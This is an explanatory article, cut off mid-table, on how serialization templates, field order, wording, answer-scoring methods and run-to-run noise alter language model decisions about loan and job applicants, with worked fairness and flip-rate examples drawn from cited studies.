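# How Input Formatting Changes Language Model Decisions About People

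## How does a record about a person become text that a language model judges?

Input formatting means arranging information as text before giving it to a language model, a program that takes in text and predicts what text should follow. Since about 2022, researchers have tested language models on judgments about people, such as whether an applicant would repay a loan, whether a résumé merits an interview or whether a patient will end up in hospital. Several software companies now sell hiring tools that work this way. The facts about a person usually start out in a database row or an uploaded document. Somebody has to turn them into a prompt, the full text that goes to the model, by choosing which facts to include, naming them, ordering them and phrasing a question. Most of these choices are not supposed to affect the outcome. If they do, two people with the same finances can get different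 answers because their files went through different software, and a gap between outcomes for men and women can appear or disappear depending on the layout.

A record is the set of stored facts about one person, and a field is one named item in it, such as age or income (papers also call this a feature, variable or column). Serialization is researchers' term for converting a record into text, and a template is the fixed pattern used to do it. A format choice is any choice of template, order, length or wording that is meant to leave the facts and the task unchanged.

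### From database row to prompt

Take an invented loan applicant. The bank's database holds her as one row:

| loan_id | age | sex | amt | dur | purp | sav | tel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4471 | 32 | F | 6200 | 48 | edu | (empty) | Y |

An engineer first selects which fields of the record to include. The German credit data, a standard research set of 1,000 loan applicants, has a field for whether the applicant has a telephone, which seems irrelevant, and another for whether the applicant is a foreign worker. A loan number should be left out because it identifies the file and carries no information about the borrower, but it is easy to include by mistake, since a script that converts every column converts that one too. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) tested ten language models on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States, and left the loan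 number in the American records. When they traced which parts of the text had pushed a model towards its answer, they found that the loan number influenced most of the American decisions. They call the tracing experiments inconclusive overall, so this is weak evidence about models in general.

Next, the engineer replaces field names such as "dur" and "purp", which mean little outside the bank, with "duration" and "purpose". Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues (2022) did this by hand from each dataset's documentation for *TabLLM*, an early system for classifying table rows with a language model. They changed the value "private", for instance, to "private sector employee". These edits help if the engineer has understood the codebook, but a misreading puts a false statement into every applicant's file.

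The fields then need an order, because text has a meaningful sequence that database columns lack. Borisov, Seßler and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models are Realistic Tabular Data Generators*, observed that turning a row into text adds artificial information about position, and they shuffled the fields during training to cancel it. Hegselmann and colleagues used a single arbitrary order for their list template.

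Here is the same applicant in three of the templates that Azime and colleagues compared. JSON is a notation that programs use to exchange data. GReaT and LIFT are named after the research systems that introduced them.

| Style | Text that reaches the model | What changed on the way |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | {"age": 32, "sex": "female", "amount": 6200, "duration": 48, "purpose": "education", "savings": null} | Keeps every selected field and marks the empty one. Gives no units: 48 could be weeks or months. |
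| GReaT | age is 32, sex is female, amount is 6200, duration is 48 months, purpose is education, savings is missing | Keeps every field. Adds a unit, and turns a blank cell into a statement that something is missing. |
| LIFT | A 32-year-old woman is applying for a loan of 6,200 euros over 48 months to pay for her education. | Drops the savings field without trace. Adds a currency, and implies that the education is her own, which the row does not establish. Makes her age and sex the subject of the sentence. |

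Under the GReaT rule, a program writes each field's name, the word "is", the value and a comma, then joins the pieces. Borisov and colleagues designed it to produce synthetic data, not to make decisions about people. The LIFT style needs a person to write a sentence for each kind of record, and that person can add facts the record doesn't contain. Dinh, Zeng and colleagues (2022) used two styles in *LIFT*, a descriptive sentence and an "x1 = …, x2 = …" pattern with no field names. Azime and colleagues borrowed the sentence style and also corrected misspelt field names when they applied it, so their comparison of LIFT with JSON mixes a change of layout with a change of wording.

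An engineer can also have another language model write the text. Hegselmann and colleagues tried three models for this, and the results were worse than with fixed templates. The models left out some fields and made up other material. When GPT-3 described a car from a table, it added that the car was "a good choice", which is roughly the judgment the second model was supposed to make.

The text must also fit within the model's input limit. Our applicant's row is short, but a medical history may cover hundreds of visits. The model in *TabLLM* accepted 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or roughly 400 words. For health insurance records, the researchers had to choose which conditions to keep, and keeping each patient's most frequent ones worked best. Dropping part of a record to meet a length limit is called truncation, and it can remove an important fact.

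The question comes last. Azime and colleagues wrote three versions for each country. In each one, they gave the model the role of a financial expert, asked how likely the person was to repay, and listed the permitted answers (Y or N for the American data, "good" or "bad" for the German, Yes or No for the Ghanaian). In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) added a sentence saying that their data came from a 2018 survey of US residents. Loan prompts often lack this kind of context. Without it, a general-purpose language model has to guess what an ordinary statistical model learns from its training data.

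### Why a conventional scoring model has no such step

Banks have long scored applicants with logistic regression, which works on numbers in fixed slots. Each field x has a weight b, which the analyst estimates from past loans, and the model computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ))

where p is the estimated probability of repayment. If the bank renames "dur" to "loan duration", 48 still meets the same weight. If it moves that column from fifth place to first and moves the weight with it, the sum comes out the same. The formula has no place for a name or a position to enter, so there is nothing for a consistent renaming or reordering to change.

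Language models use field names. *TabLLM* tested a version that labeled every value with another field's name, and accuracy fell when the model had few or no training examples. *On the Usefulness of Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2023) compared methods for generating synthetic tables, and only GReaT, which uses a language model, took the meaning of field names into account.

Conventional models also involve arbitrary choices. For their logistic regression benchmark, Azime and colleagues dropped missing values, replaced categories with integers and rescaled the numbers. Borisov and colleagues point out that numbering categories can impose a ranking that does not exist. But the analyst makes these choices before estimating the model's weights, so the weights adapt to them. A language model used without further training has not adapted to the bank's template. Training provides some of this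 adjustment. In *TabLLM*, the advantage of full sentences over a plain list had disappeared once the model had trained on eight labelled records.

### Solved examples and the reading of the answer

A zero-shot prompt contains only the applicant's record and the question. A few-shot prompt first gives some solved cases, each one a past applicant in the same template followed by the correct answer. These examples add text to the prompt but don't change the model itself. Azime and colleagues used two, four, six or eight examples, balanced between men and women. Few-shot prompting requires further choices, including which past applicants to show and in what order. Hegselmann and colleagues use "few-shot" to mean fine-tuning, which changes the model's internal parameters using a handful of labelled records, so their few-shot results are not directly comparable with those of Azime and colleagues'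 loan study.

The model's output still has to become a decision, and there are three common ways to do it.

The simplest way to get a decision from the model is to let it write an answer and have a program search the text for "yes" or "no". Dinh and colleagues compared the output with a list of allowed answers and counted anything not on the list as an error. Such answers were very rare in their tests. If a bank uses the model, somebody has to decide what an unreadable answer means for the applicant, whereas in a benchmark it only lowers the score slightly.

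Another way to get a decision is to ask the model for a score and apply a cutoff. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, had four current models judge 210 synthetic résumés, both as shortlist-or-reject decisions and as scores from 0 to 100. The cutoff at which a model's scores best matched its own decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For one software job, MiniMax-M3 gave the baseline résumé an average score of 72.0, and 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications. When asked for a decision instead, it shortlisted both versions every time. If an employer applied DeepSeek's cutoff to MiniMax's scores, even the complete résumé's average would fall below it.

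The method most common in research is log-likelihood scoring, which ignores what the model would write and uses the probabilities it assigns to fixed answer words. Cruz and colleagues offer two options, A and B, and compute

r = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

with a decision for A if r exceeds 0.5. Suppose that for our applicant the model gives "Y" a probability of 0.30 and "N" 0.20, with the remaining half spread over other words. Then r is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6, and she gets the loan. If a different template moved those figures to 0.22 and 0.26, r would be about 0.46 and she would not. Azime and colleagues also scored their loan decisions from answer-word probabilities. The method needs access to those probabilities, which not every commercial provider gives.

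A model's accuracy can depend heavily on how its answer is requested and read. Cruz and colleagues had models predict from ten census fields whether a person earned more than $50,000, once by reading the probabilities of the answer words and once by asking for a numerical probability. With the second method, accuracy fell from 72% to 48% for one version of Yi 34B but rose from 65% to 78% for the base version of Mixtral 8x7B. The question changed along with the reading method, so the differences reflect both changes, and these models date from 2024 or earlier. Still, the model and records stayed the same in each comparison, which is a good reason to treat the whole configuration as the thing being tested, meaning the model together with its template, field order, truncation rule, wording and way of reading the answer. Roy and colleagues likewise assess the configured hiring system, not the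 underlying model alone.

### Two gaps between groups

Researchers who ask whether a format favours one group mostly report two numbers. Write Ŷ = 1 for an approval and Y = 1 for an applicant who in fact qualified, for example by repaying. The statistical parity gap is the difference in approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | man) − P(Ŷ = 1 | woman)

The equal opportunity gap is the same difference among qualified people only:

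P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, man) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, woman)

With this order of subtraction, a positive number means that women do worse. Suppose a bank runs the same 200 applicants through two templates, and only the women's results change:

| | Men, both templates | Women, template 1 | Women, template 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Approved | 55 | 40 | 40 |
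| Approved and would repay | 48 | 35 | 40 |

The statistical parity gap is 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15 under both templates. The equal opportunity gap is 48/60 − 35/50 = 0.10 under template 1 and 48/60 − 40/50 = 0 under template 2. Switching from template 1 to template 2 changed the decisions for ten women. Five who would have repaid gained a loan, and five who would not have repaid lost one. An auditor who looked only at approval rates would have missed these changes. The flip rate is the share of decisions that differ between two formats, here 10 in 200, or 5%. In a real system, part of the flip rate would be the noise floor, the share of decisions that change when the model runs again on identical input.

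A rule that approves or refuses everybody scores zero on both gap measures, so a gap of zero is not necessarily a good result. In the loan study, LLaMA-3-8B scored 0.00 on both gaps in all three countries when given JSON input and no examples, and Azime and colleagues report that the models they tested often gave every applicant the same answer.

The equal opportunity gap also depends on what counts as qualified. The prompt for the Ghanaian data is about repayment, but the outcome in that dataset is whether the lender granted the loan. Applicants therefore count as qualified if a past lender approved them. If past lenders treated women unfairly, the gap is still measured as if their decisions were correct.

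### Who makes these choices

In commercial hiring software, several parties make these choices. Lever's *Talent Fit AI Brief* describes a tool that anonymizes the résumé, then prompts a language model to act as a recruiter and judge the candidate's fit with the job description. The vendor wrote the prompt, and the employer wrote the job description. If the employer later edits the description, the tool evaluates the candidates again. PageUp's *AI Transparency Statement* describes a matching feature in which a model infers the required skills and their weights from the job description. The employer can adjust both before matching starts. Greenhouse's Talent Matching feature runs on OpenAI's models and compares résumés with criteria that the employer has defined and weighted.

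Applicants also make format choices, mostly without knowing it. They choose the layout and phrasing of their résumés, and sometimes they can correct errors in the conversion. Microsoft tells job seekers that an AI parser will fill in their profile from the uploaded file and that they should check what it extracted. A loan applicant whose data are in a bank's table generally cannot see the text built from her row.

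The use of language models is better documented in hiring than in credit. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) reports a trial on 64 real applicants for a software engineering job. The system turned their documents into structured profiles and scored the profiles, and a human made the final decision. It took 1.70 hours per qualified candidate, compared with 3.33 for an experienced recruiter. In credit, PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. Language models draft the memos, but the scoring may well still run on conventional models. PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026) reports that the bank uses AI agents for compliance reviews of small-business loan applicants, a step related to the credit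 decision but separate from it, and that this cut the reviews from eight to ten hours to under one.

The exact text that a model received probably often goes unrecorded, partly because the vendor controls the template while the employer is responsible for the decision and sets the policy on records. Greenhouse's *Operational readiness guide* leaves customers to decide what to document and how long to keep the AI's output. The candidate file that Greenhouse lets employers export includes two outputs, the match category and the reasoning. Even the architecture that Roy and colleagues designed with audits in mind does not list the assembled prompt among the things to store, although it keeps the source evidence, assessments, screening rules and permissions. Their tests also leave out the extraction of résumé data. Engineers tend to treat serialization as a routine technical detail. *Evaluating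 LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) notes that individual recruiters also use language models for ad hoc decisions, some of which happen outside formal systems. A recruiter who pastes a résumé into a chatbot chooses a template, an order and a question on the spot.

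## How is sensitivity to format measured, and how much of it is real?

A change of format can alter a model's average accuracy and its answers about particular people. Early research mostly looked at accuracy because benchmark results are averages. But an applicant is judged in only one format, and a different format could change the decision about her even if average accuracy stayed the same.

An invented example shows how the common measures differ. A bank knows which of five past applicants repaid, and it runs all five through four templates, A to D.

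| Applicant | Repaid? | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| 2 | yes | approve | deny | approve | deny |
| 3 | no | deny | deny | deny | deny |
| 4 | no | approve | deny | deny | deny |
| 5 | yes | approve | approve | deny | deny |
| Accuracy | | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% |

The spread is the best accuracy minus the worst, here 20 percentage points. Some researchers report the standard deviation of accuracy across formats instead.

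Templates A and B are equally accurate, but they disagree about applicants 2 and 4, so the flip rate between them is 40%.

Self-consistency is the chance that two randomly chosen formats agree on a case. If k of m formats approve someone, it is

[k(k − 1) + (m − k)(m − k − 1)] / [m(m − 1)]

Two of the four templates approve applicant 2, so the share of ordered template pairs that agree is (2 + 2) / 12, or 1/3. This share is 1 for applicant 1 and averages 0.63 over all five applicants. The remaining 0.37 equals the flip rate averaged over every pair of templates.

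A related measure, ambiguity, is the share of people for whom the model's answer changes under at least one of the formats. Here it is three in five. Neither ambiguity nor the spread can fall as researchers add formats, so a figure from a study with 12 templates is not comparable with one from a study with 300.

All of these measures would usually be above zero for a model that ignored format completely but answered partly at random, so researchers need to compare each one with the noise floor.

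### The 76-point result and the reply to it

Much of the concern about formatting goes back to Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023). In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, they changed only the separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering style of prompts. They sampled ten formats for each of 53 tasks and tested models of the time, including LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5. The largest spread in accuracy between equivalent formats was 76 percentage points, for LLaMA-2-13B on one task, and the median spread was 7.5 points. Larger models and models with extra training to follow instructions were sensitive too, and a format that suited one model often didn't suit another.

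Sclar and colleagues used log-likelihood scoring for most of their results. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of scoring produces much of the apparent sensitivity. For example, if a model would write out the correct answer in words, a scoring program that compares only the probabilities of the letters A to D can still pick a wrong letter, and it may do so under one template but not another.

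To test this, Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. They scored the results in the conventional way, then by having each model write its answer and a second language model judge whether it matched the correct one. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The standard deviation fell to 0.005 when the second model judged the written answers. On a mathematics benchmark, where the conventional scoring program already recognized equivalent expressions, both methods showed little variation. A different judge model gave nearly the same accuracies, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one lenient judge.

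Hua and colleagues' results are good evidence that log-likelihood scoring can greatly exaggerate sensitivity in benchmark averages. They are weaker evidence about the 76-point difference Sclar and colleagues found, because Hua and colleagues tested other models and varied the wording of instructions, while Sclar and colleagues varied punctuation and layout. Later researchers have largely accepted the general point. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), on giving psychological questionnaires to language models, treats how answers are read as one source of measured sensitivity, along with the prompt.

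For decisions about people, though, a scoring artifact can determine the actual outcome. If a lender takes its decisions from the probabilities a model assigns to the answer words, as Azime and colleagues did in their loan study, the applicant gets whatever that method produces, and nobody checks what the model would have written. Whether Hua and colleagues' objection applies to a deployed system depends on how that system turns output into a decision.

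Large format effects still occur in newer models, but they look more like isolated failures than a general weakness. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared plain text, prose and tables in prompts with 40 or 80 instructions. For nearly every model, how well it followed the instructions varied by no more than about 2.5 points between formats. Gemini Flash, however, scored 11 to 18 points lower with prose or tables than with plain text. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the model had often returned a fragment of its internal rule-checking instead of the essay, so the drop was not a scoring error.

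In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered yes to 98.7% of cases in a legal classification task when the prompt included solved examples. With a simpler prompt and no examples, it answered yes to 45.5%, close to the true share of about half. Removing examples is a bigger change than rearranging a layout, but an engineer might reasonably choose either prompt.

The direction of the effect also varies by model. *AcuityBench* (2026) tested how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, once as a formal question and once in conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 was right in 85.3% of cases with the formal question and 72.7% in conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash did 7 points better in conversation. GPT-5.4 scored 77.2% in both formats, though it may not have judged the same cases correctly each time.

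### What a steady average leaves out

For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues also sampled 50 questions, collected one model's answers under all 12 templates, and asked human annotators which were correct. For 73% of questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52%.

Hua and colleagues present this as further evidence of stability. But it also means that whether the model answered correctly depended on the template for 80 of the 300 questions (27%). On ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's standard deviation across templates was only 0.005, 14% of the sampled questions were still answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others.

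A question counted as unstable if even one of the 12 templates gave a different result, so two templates picked at random would disagree on fewer than 27% of questions. The check also didn't subtract a noise floor. But the annotators compared only whether answers were correct, so a model that chose B under one template and C under another, both wrong, counted as stable. So at most 73% of questions got the same answer under every template.

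Simple arithmetic explains how accuracy can hold steady while answers change. Take a yes/no task with n people, and two formats that each have accuracy a. When the formats disagree about someone, one of them must be right and the other wrong. Every disagreement therefore uses up one error, and each format makes only (1 − a)n errors. So

number of disagreements ≤ (1 − a)n + (1 − a)n = 2(1 − a)n

At 80% accuracy on 1,000 people, each format makes 200 errors. If they are the same 200 people, the formats never disagree. If the two sets of errors don't overlap at all, the formats disagree about 400 people. With statistically independent errors, the expected number would be 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 1,000, or 320. Two formats given to the same model probably share many errors, so real figures should usually fall below that. Even at 95% accuracy, up to 100 people in 1,000 could get a different answer. (The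 limit applies to accuracies of at least 50%. With more than two possible answers, formats can also disagree when both are wrong.)

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models factual and mathematical questions in several wordings, after checking that the wordings meant the same thing. Average accuracy mostly changed by 0 to 5 points. They then compared each model's result on the original wording with its most common result across all wordings. For a small Qwen model on a benchmark of common misconceptions, accuracy was identical by both measures, but the results differed on 23% of questions. Some of these differences were between a wrong answer and no answer. For GPT-4.1 on school mathematics, the results differed on only 3% of questions. Larger models were generally more consistent, as were models that reasoned at length before answering.

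Gains and losses in accuracy can also cancel out when the model changes instead of the wording. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared models with versions compressed to save memory. In 145 of 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model had the same accuracy as the original, yet the median share of answers that changed between right and wrong was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right.

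A developer can't solve the problem just by choosing the most accurate prompt. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) tested many prompts for extracting information from clinical records with Llama 3 70B. Prompts of similar accuracy had very different flip rates, and some of the most accurate were among the unstable ones.

Group statistics can miss changed decisions in the same way. Suppose a bank switches from template 1 to template 2, and the results for 1,000 applicants are as follows:

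| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Approved under template 1 | 300 | 250 |
| Approved before, denied now | 40 | 40 |
| Denied before, approved now | 40 | 40 |
| Approved under template 2 | 300 | 250 |

Both templates approve 60% of men and 50% of women, so the statistical parity gap is 10 points either way. Yet 160 people get a different decision when the template changes, a flip rate of 16%. If 25 of the 40 people in each of the four changed groups would have repaid, the equal opportunity gap and overall accuracy also stay the same. In the earlier example with 200 applicants, the equal opportunity gap showed changes that approval rates had missed. Here the bank would have to compare the decisions one by one to find the changes. Whether any of those 160 people could contest the outcome is a legal question.

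### The noise floor

Some decisions change even when the format stays the same. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and a parameter called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, a model should always pick the most probable word, so the same prompt should produce the same answer.

Commercial services often give different answers to identical inputs, even at temperature zero. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran each input ten times at that setting. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on only two-thirds of professional accounting questions. On some tasks, a model's accuracy differed by 5 to 15 points between its best and worst runs.

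*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines (quoted by the software developer Willison, 2025), explains that servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size slightly affects the numbers the model computes, which occasionally changes a word in its output. An applicant's result could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment.

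Other differences are easier to control but also easier to overlook. The text that reaches a model often includes a line with the current date, which the user never sees. *Dating the Model* (2026) got identical outputs across runs when it held that date fixed. An auditor who repeats a test the next day may wrongly assume that the input is unchanged.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) shows how much a rerun can change the interpretation of a result. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts and called each comparison a win, a loss or a tie. Rerunning the same setup moved the overall score by about one point but changed 21.2% of the outcomes, which is a measure of that setup's noise. When Yorke added a short description of the task, 23.3% of outcomes differed from the default. Without a rerun, that would look like a large effect of wording. Subtracting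 the average noise of the two setups left an effect of 3.8 percentage points. Subtracting the default setup's noise alone left 2.1 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

Yorke also asked for the verdict alone, without any reasoning, and dropped several related instructions. This changed 41.6% of outcomes, 28.2 points more than noise. The shorter setup was also more repeatable, since rerunning it changed only 5.6% of outcomes. The noise floor therefore depends on the format, and an auditor has to measure it separately for each format being compared.

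The subtraction has a precise meaning for yes/no decisions. Suppose a person's chance of approval is p under one format and q under the other, and that runs are independent. The chance that the two formats give different answers is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the first format differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the second with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of those rerun rates leaves

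p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (p − q)²

The excess over noise is the squared difference between the two chances of approval, averaged over everyone. Squaring makes moderate shifts look small. If a new template lowers an applicant's chance from 60% to 40%, the excess is 0.2², or 4 percentage points. An excess of 4 percentage points across a whole population could mean that the format fully reversed the decision for 4 people in 100, or that it shifted everyone's chances by 20 percentage points. To tell these apart, the bank has to run each case many times under each format.

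Noise can also harm applicants. If an applicant has a 50% chance of approval under every format, format makes no difference, but whether she gets the loan is still random.

Noise and format are most likely to change decisions about applicants near the cutoff, and may never affect decisions about strong applicants. In Yorke's reruns, 43% of the comparisons that had been exact ties changed, compared with about 5% of those with the clearest preferences. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the model's word probabilities directly on several types of hardware. Random variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1, and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

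Some instability remains even in recent models after researchers remove noise. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before each question. They sampled each question 20 times without the extra words and 20 times with them. To estimate the noise, they repeatedly drew two sets of results from the runs without extra words and treated one set as if it came from the altered prompt. Any difference between those sets had to be chance, so they subtracted it.

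Accuracy for GPT-5.5 moved by no more than 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks, but the average change per question, counting gains and losses alike, was between 1.4 and 4.9 points after the correction. For Mistral-Large-3 it reached 11.3 points. These prompts contained added nonsense, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a switch from JSON to sentences would change a decision. They show, however, that a strong current model's results on individual questions can change while its average accuracy barely does. Different models also had almost no affected questions in common, so testing one model won't identify the vulnerable cases for another.

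Many studies of format have no such correction. Faghih and colleagues used settings that should remove randomness, but Atil and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't enough for models on commercial servers. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variation in results into the difficulty of the question, the effect of the prompt and the difference between runs. It assumes that runs barely differ, so it treats its estimate of the prompt's effect as an upper limit. It is sensible to read most published flip rates as upper limits too.

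The measured effect also depends on the baseline. *Framing Matters* (2026) compares its results with the changes caused by simple paraphrasing. This baseline suits a study of emotional or persuasive framing, but an auditor who used it to study format would subtract part of the effect they want to measure.

Noise also complicates studies of decisions about people. In *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), changing demographic details altered at most 4.7% of decisions in any of ten domains, which is within the study's 5% allowance for noise. Without that comparison, 4.7% might have looked like discrimination. But a flip rate counts changes without regard to direction. If nearly all of the changes went against one group, they would produce a real gap even at a rate no higher than noise.

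*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) distinguishes "profiling", meaning systematic differences in decisions between kinds of people, from "arbitrariness", meaning changes due to wording, option order or chance. When a model decided on money for customers with complaints, two versions of the same complaint written in different styles got different decisions in 2.6% to 6.3% of cases.

A faulty comparison can also create a false effect that persists when the test is rerun. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, reworded the instructions in a hiring test, and the change seemed to shift the gap between Black and white applicants by 0.32. They then noticed that the two groups of names had appeared on different applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect was 0.01.

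### Equally accurate, but for different people

The problem of equally good systems disagreeing about individuals is older than language models. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) named it predictive multiplicity in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. They studied simple scoring models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. For each of eight datasets, they found the most accurate such model, then searched every alternative whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher.

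In one dataset on rearrest, switching to a single alternative model could change the prediction for 17% of people. For 44%, at least one of the alternatives gave the opposite prediction. Marx and colleagues also proved a more general version of the limit derived above. If the best model has error rate R and the alternative is at most ε worse, their predictions can differ on no more than 2R + ε of cases. This limit rises with the error rate, and because the best model here was wrong 32.7% of the time, it was about 66%.

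In the data on violent rearrest, the choice between nearly equivalent models could reverse the prediction for 72.9% of African-Americans but 37.2% of white people. Two groups can therefore have similar average outcomes and still differ in the share of people whose outcomes depend on a developer's arbitrary choice.

These figures describe what a deliberate search can find. When Marx and colleagues looked only at alternatives that a standard fitting method produced, the 44% fell to 10% and the 17% to 7%. Likewise, a dozen templates that engineers might plausibly write will usually reveal less disagreement than a search for the most disruptive ones. For most audits, the plausible templates are the better test.

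*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) introduced self-consistency as a measure of how much different trained models agree about a person. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) applied it to prompts by keeping the model fixed and varying the prompt. They used the term "prompt multiplicity" for cases where prompts with similar accuracy lead to different answers on individual questions.

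In one experiment, only the order of the answer options changed on a benchmark of medical exam questions. Llama2-13B-Chat was right about 35% of the time, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point. But its answer changed at least once on about 60% of the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct had nearly the same accuracy, and its answers changed on 31% of the questions.

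The 60% is a poor guide to what a current lending or hiring system would do, because the models are old and an accuracy of 35% leaves a lot of room for disagreement. Ganesh and colleagues also read the answers from the model's probabilities, the kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues criticized. The comparison between the two Llama models is more useful, since they were scored the same way and were about equally accurate, yet one was twice as unstable as the other. Because the benchmark consists of exam questions, it can't show whether prompt multiplicity affects some groups of people more than others, as model choice did in the rearrest data.

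It is also unclear how many of these changes affect the outcome for the person. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, notes that research on multiplicity generally doesn't test whether differences between models influence the people who make the final decision. A loan officer who looks closely at borderline files might correct some of the changes, or might accept whichever answer the model happened to give with that template.

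## Why would the same facts in a different layout get a different answer?

Unlike a conventional scoring model, a language model computes its answer from the whole text it receives, including the spacing, punctuation and order. Researchers have found several ways these details can affect the answer, but they usually can't tell which of them caused a particular decision to change.

### Splitting text into tokens

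Before the model processes anything, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. GPT-4's tokenizer cuts long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so "1337" becomes "133" and "7" (*TokSuite*, 2025). By the same rule, our loan applicant's "6200" becomes "620" and "0", while "6,200" becomes "6", a comma and "200". Qwen models process numbers one digit at a time, which tends to improve arithmetic, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026).

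Tokenization alone probably explains little, though. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested models on the same text split into tokens in unusual ways, and models trained to follow instructions still performed extremely well. But grouping digits from the right improved arithmetic on large numbers by 33%, so a thousands separator might help a model add or compare large amounts.

### Reading in sequence

Nearly all current language models are transformers. They turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then update the vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, attention weights determine how much information from each token goes into another token's vector. Causal masking limits this to information from the token itself and the tokens before it. In "age is 32, sex is female", the vectors for sex can therefore contain information about age, but the vectors for age contain nothing about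 sex. Swapping the two fields reverses this.

Position therefore matters even in a model that has learned nothing. Take a text of three tokens and a model with two layers, in which each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it. After the first layer, the last token consists of one third of each. In the second layer it averages all three updated tokens, and the first token is already part of every one of them. Real models also have residual connections, which carry a token's own vector past the attention step. If each layer takes half from attention and half from the residual connection, the shares in the final vector change again:

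| | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Half attention, half residual | 32% | 24% | 44% |

In the second row, the middle token has the least influence.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) analysed how masks and position signals favour some places in a text. Its model left out residual connections and predicted that all influence would end up on the first token of a very deep network, which doesn't happen in practice. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, added them and derived the U-shape exactly for untrained models. With attention alone and H layers, a token at fraction x of the way through a long text has influence

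(ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer of attention, a token's influence on the output is the same at every position. With more layers, influence becomes very large near the start of the prompt, and residual connections add a peak at the end, giving a U-shape. A 24-layer Qwen2 model had this U-shape both before and after training. Chowdhury also argues that smaller U-shapes form between separators within a text, so a field in the middle of one record could lose influence even when the record is near the end of the prompt.

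*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly each token influenced the next predicted word in ten trained models. A calculation based on masking, residual connections and position signals came close to the measured pattern, with an average discrepancy of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.62 for attention alone. These are averages over many texts. The paper leaves open whether the pattern causes mistakes on actual tasks, and Chowdhury doesn't claim that training could never overcome it.

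### A test with made-up numbers

Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, tested format changes on a task where the layout clearly should not matter. They generated data from a simple rule,

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + β₁₀X₁₀ + ε

where the ten weights β are fixed numbers between 0 and 1, and ε is a small random error. Because the data were new, no model could have seen them in training. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini 10, 20 or 500 solved examples in the prompt, or fine-tuned it on 4,000, and had it predict Y for 1,000 new cases. It did reasonably well. With normally distributed inputs, its predictions were off by 0.92 on average with ten examples and by 0.12 after fine-tuning. Linear regression was off by 0.08, and always guessing the average gave an error of 1.53.

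They then made five changes that should have no effect:

- renaming the fields from "X0", "X1" and so on to "First_Variable", "Second_Variable" and so on
- shuffling the order of the fields, in the same way for every case
- rounding the values from 15 digits to 10
- replacing sentences with JSON
- reversing the solved examples, or changing their order during fine-tuning

Their measure of sensitivity is the change in average error, as a percentage of the original error and ignoring direction. These are the results for normally distributed inputs:

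| Change | 10 examples | 20 examples | 500 examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field names | 26.1% | 28.0% | 29.5% | 2.2% |
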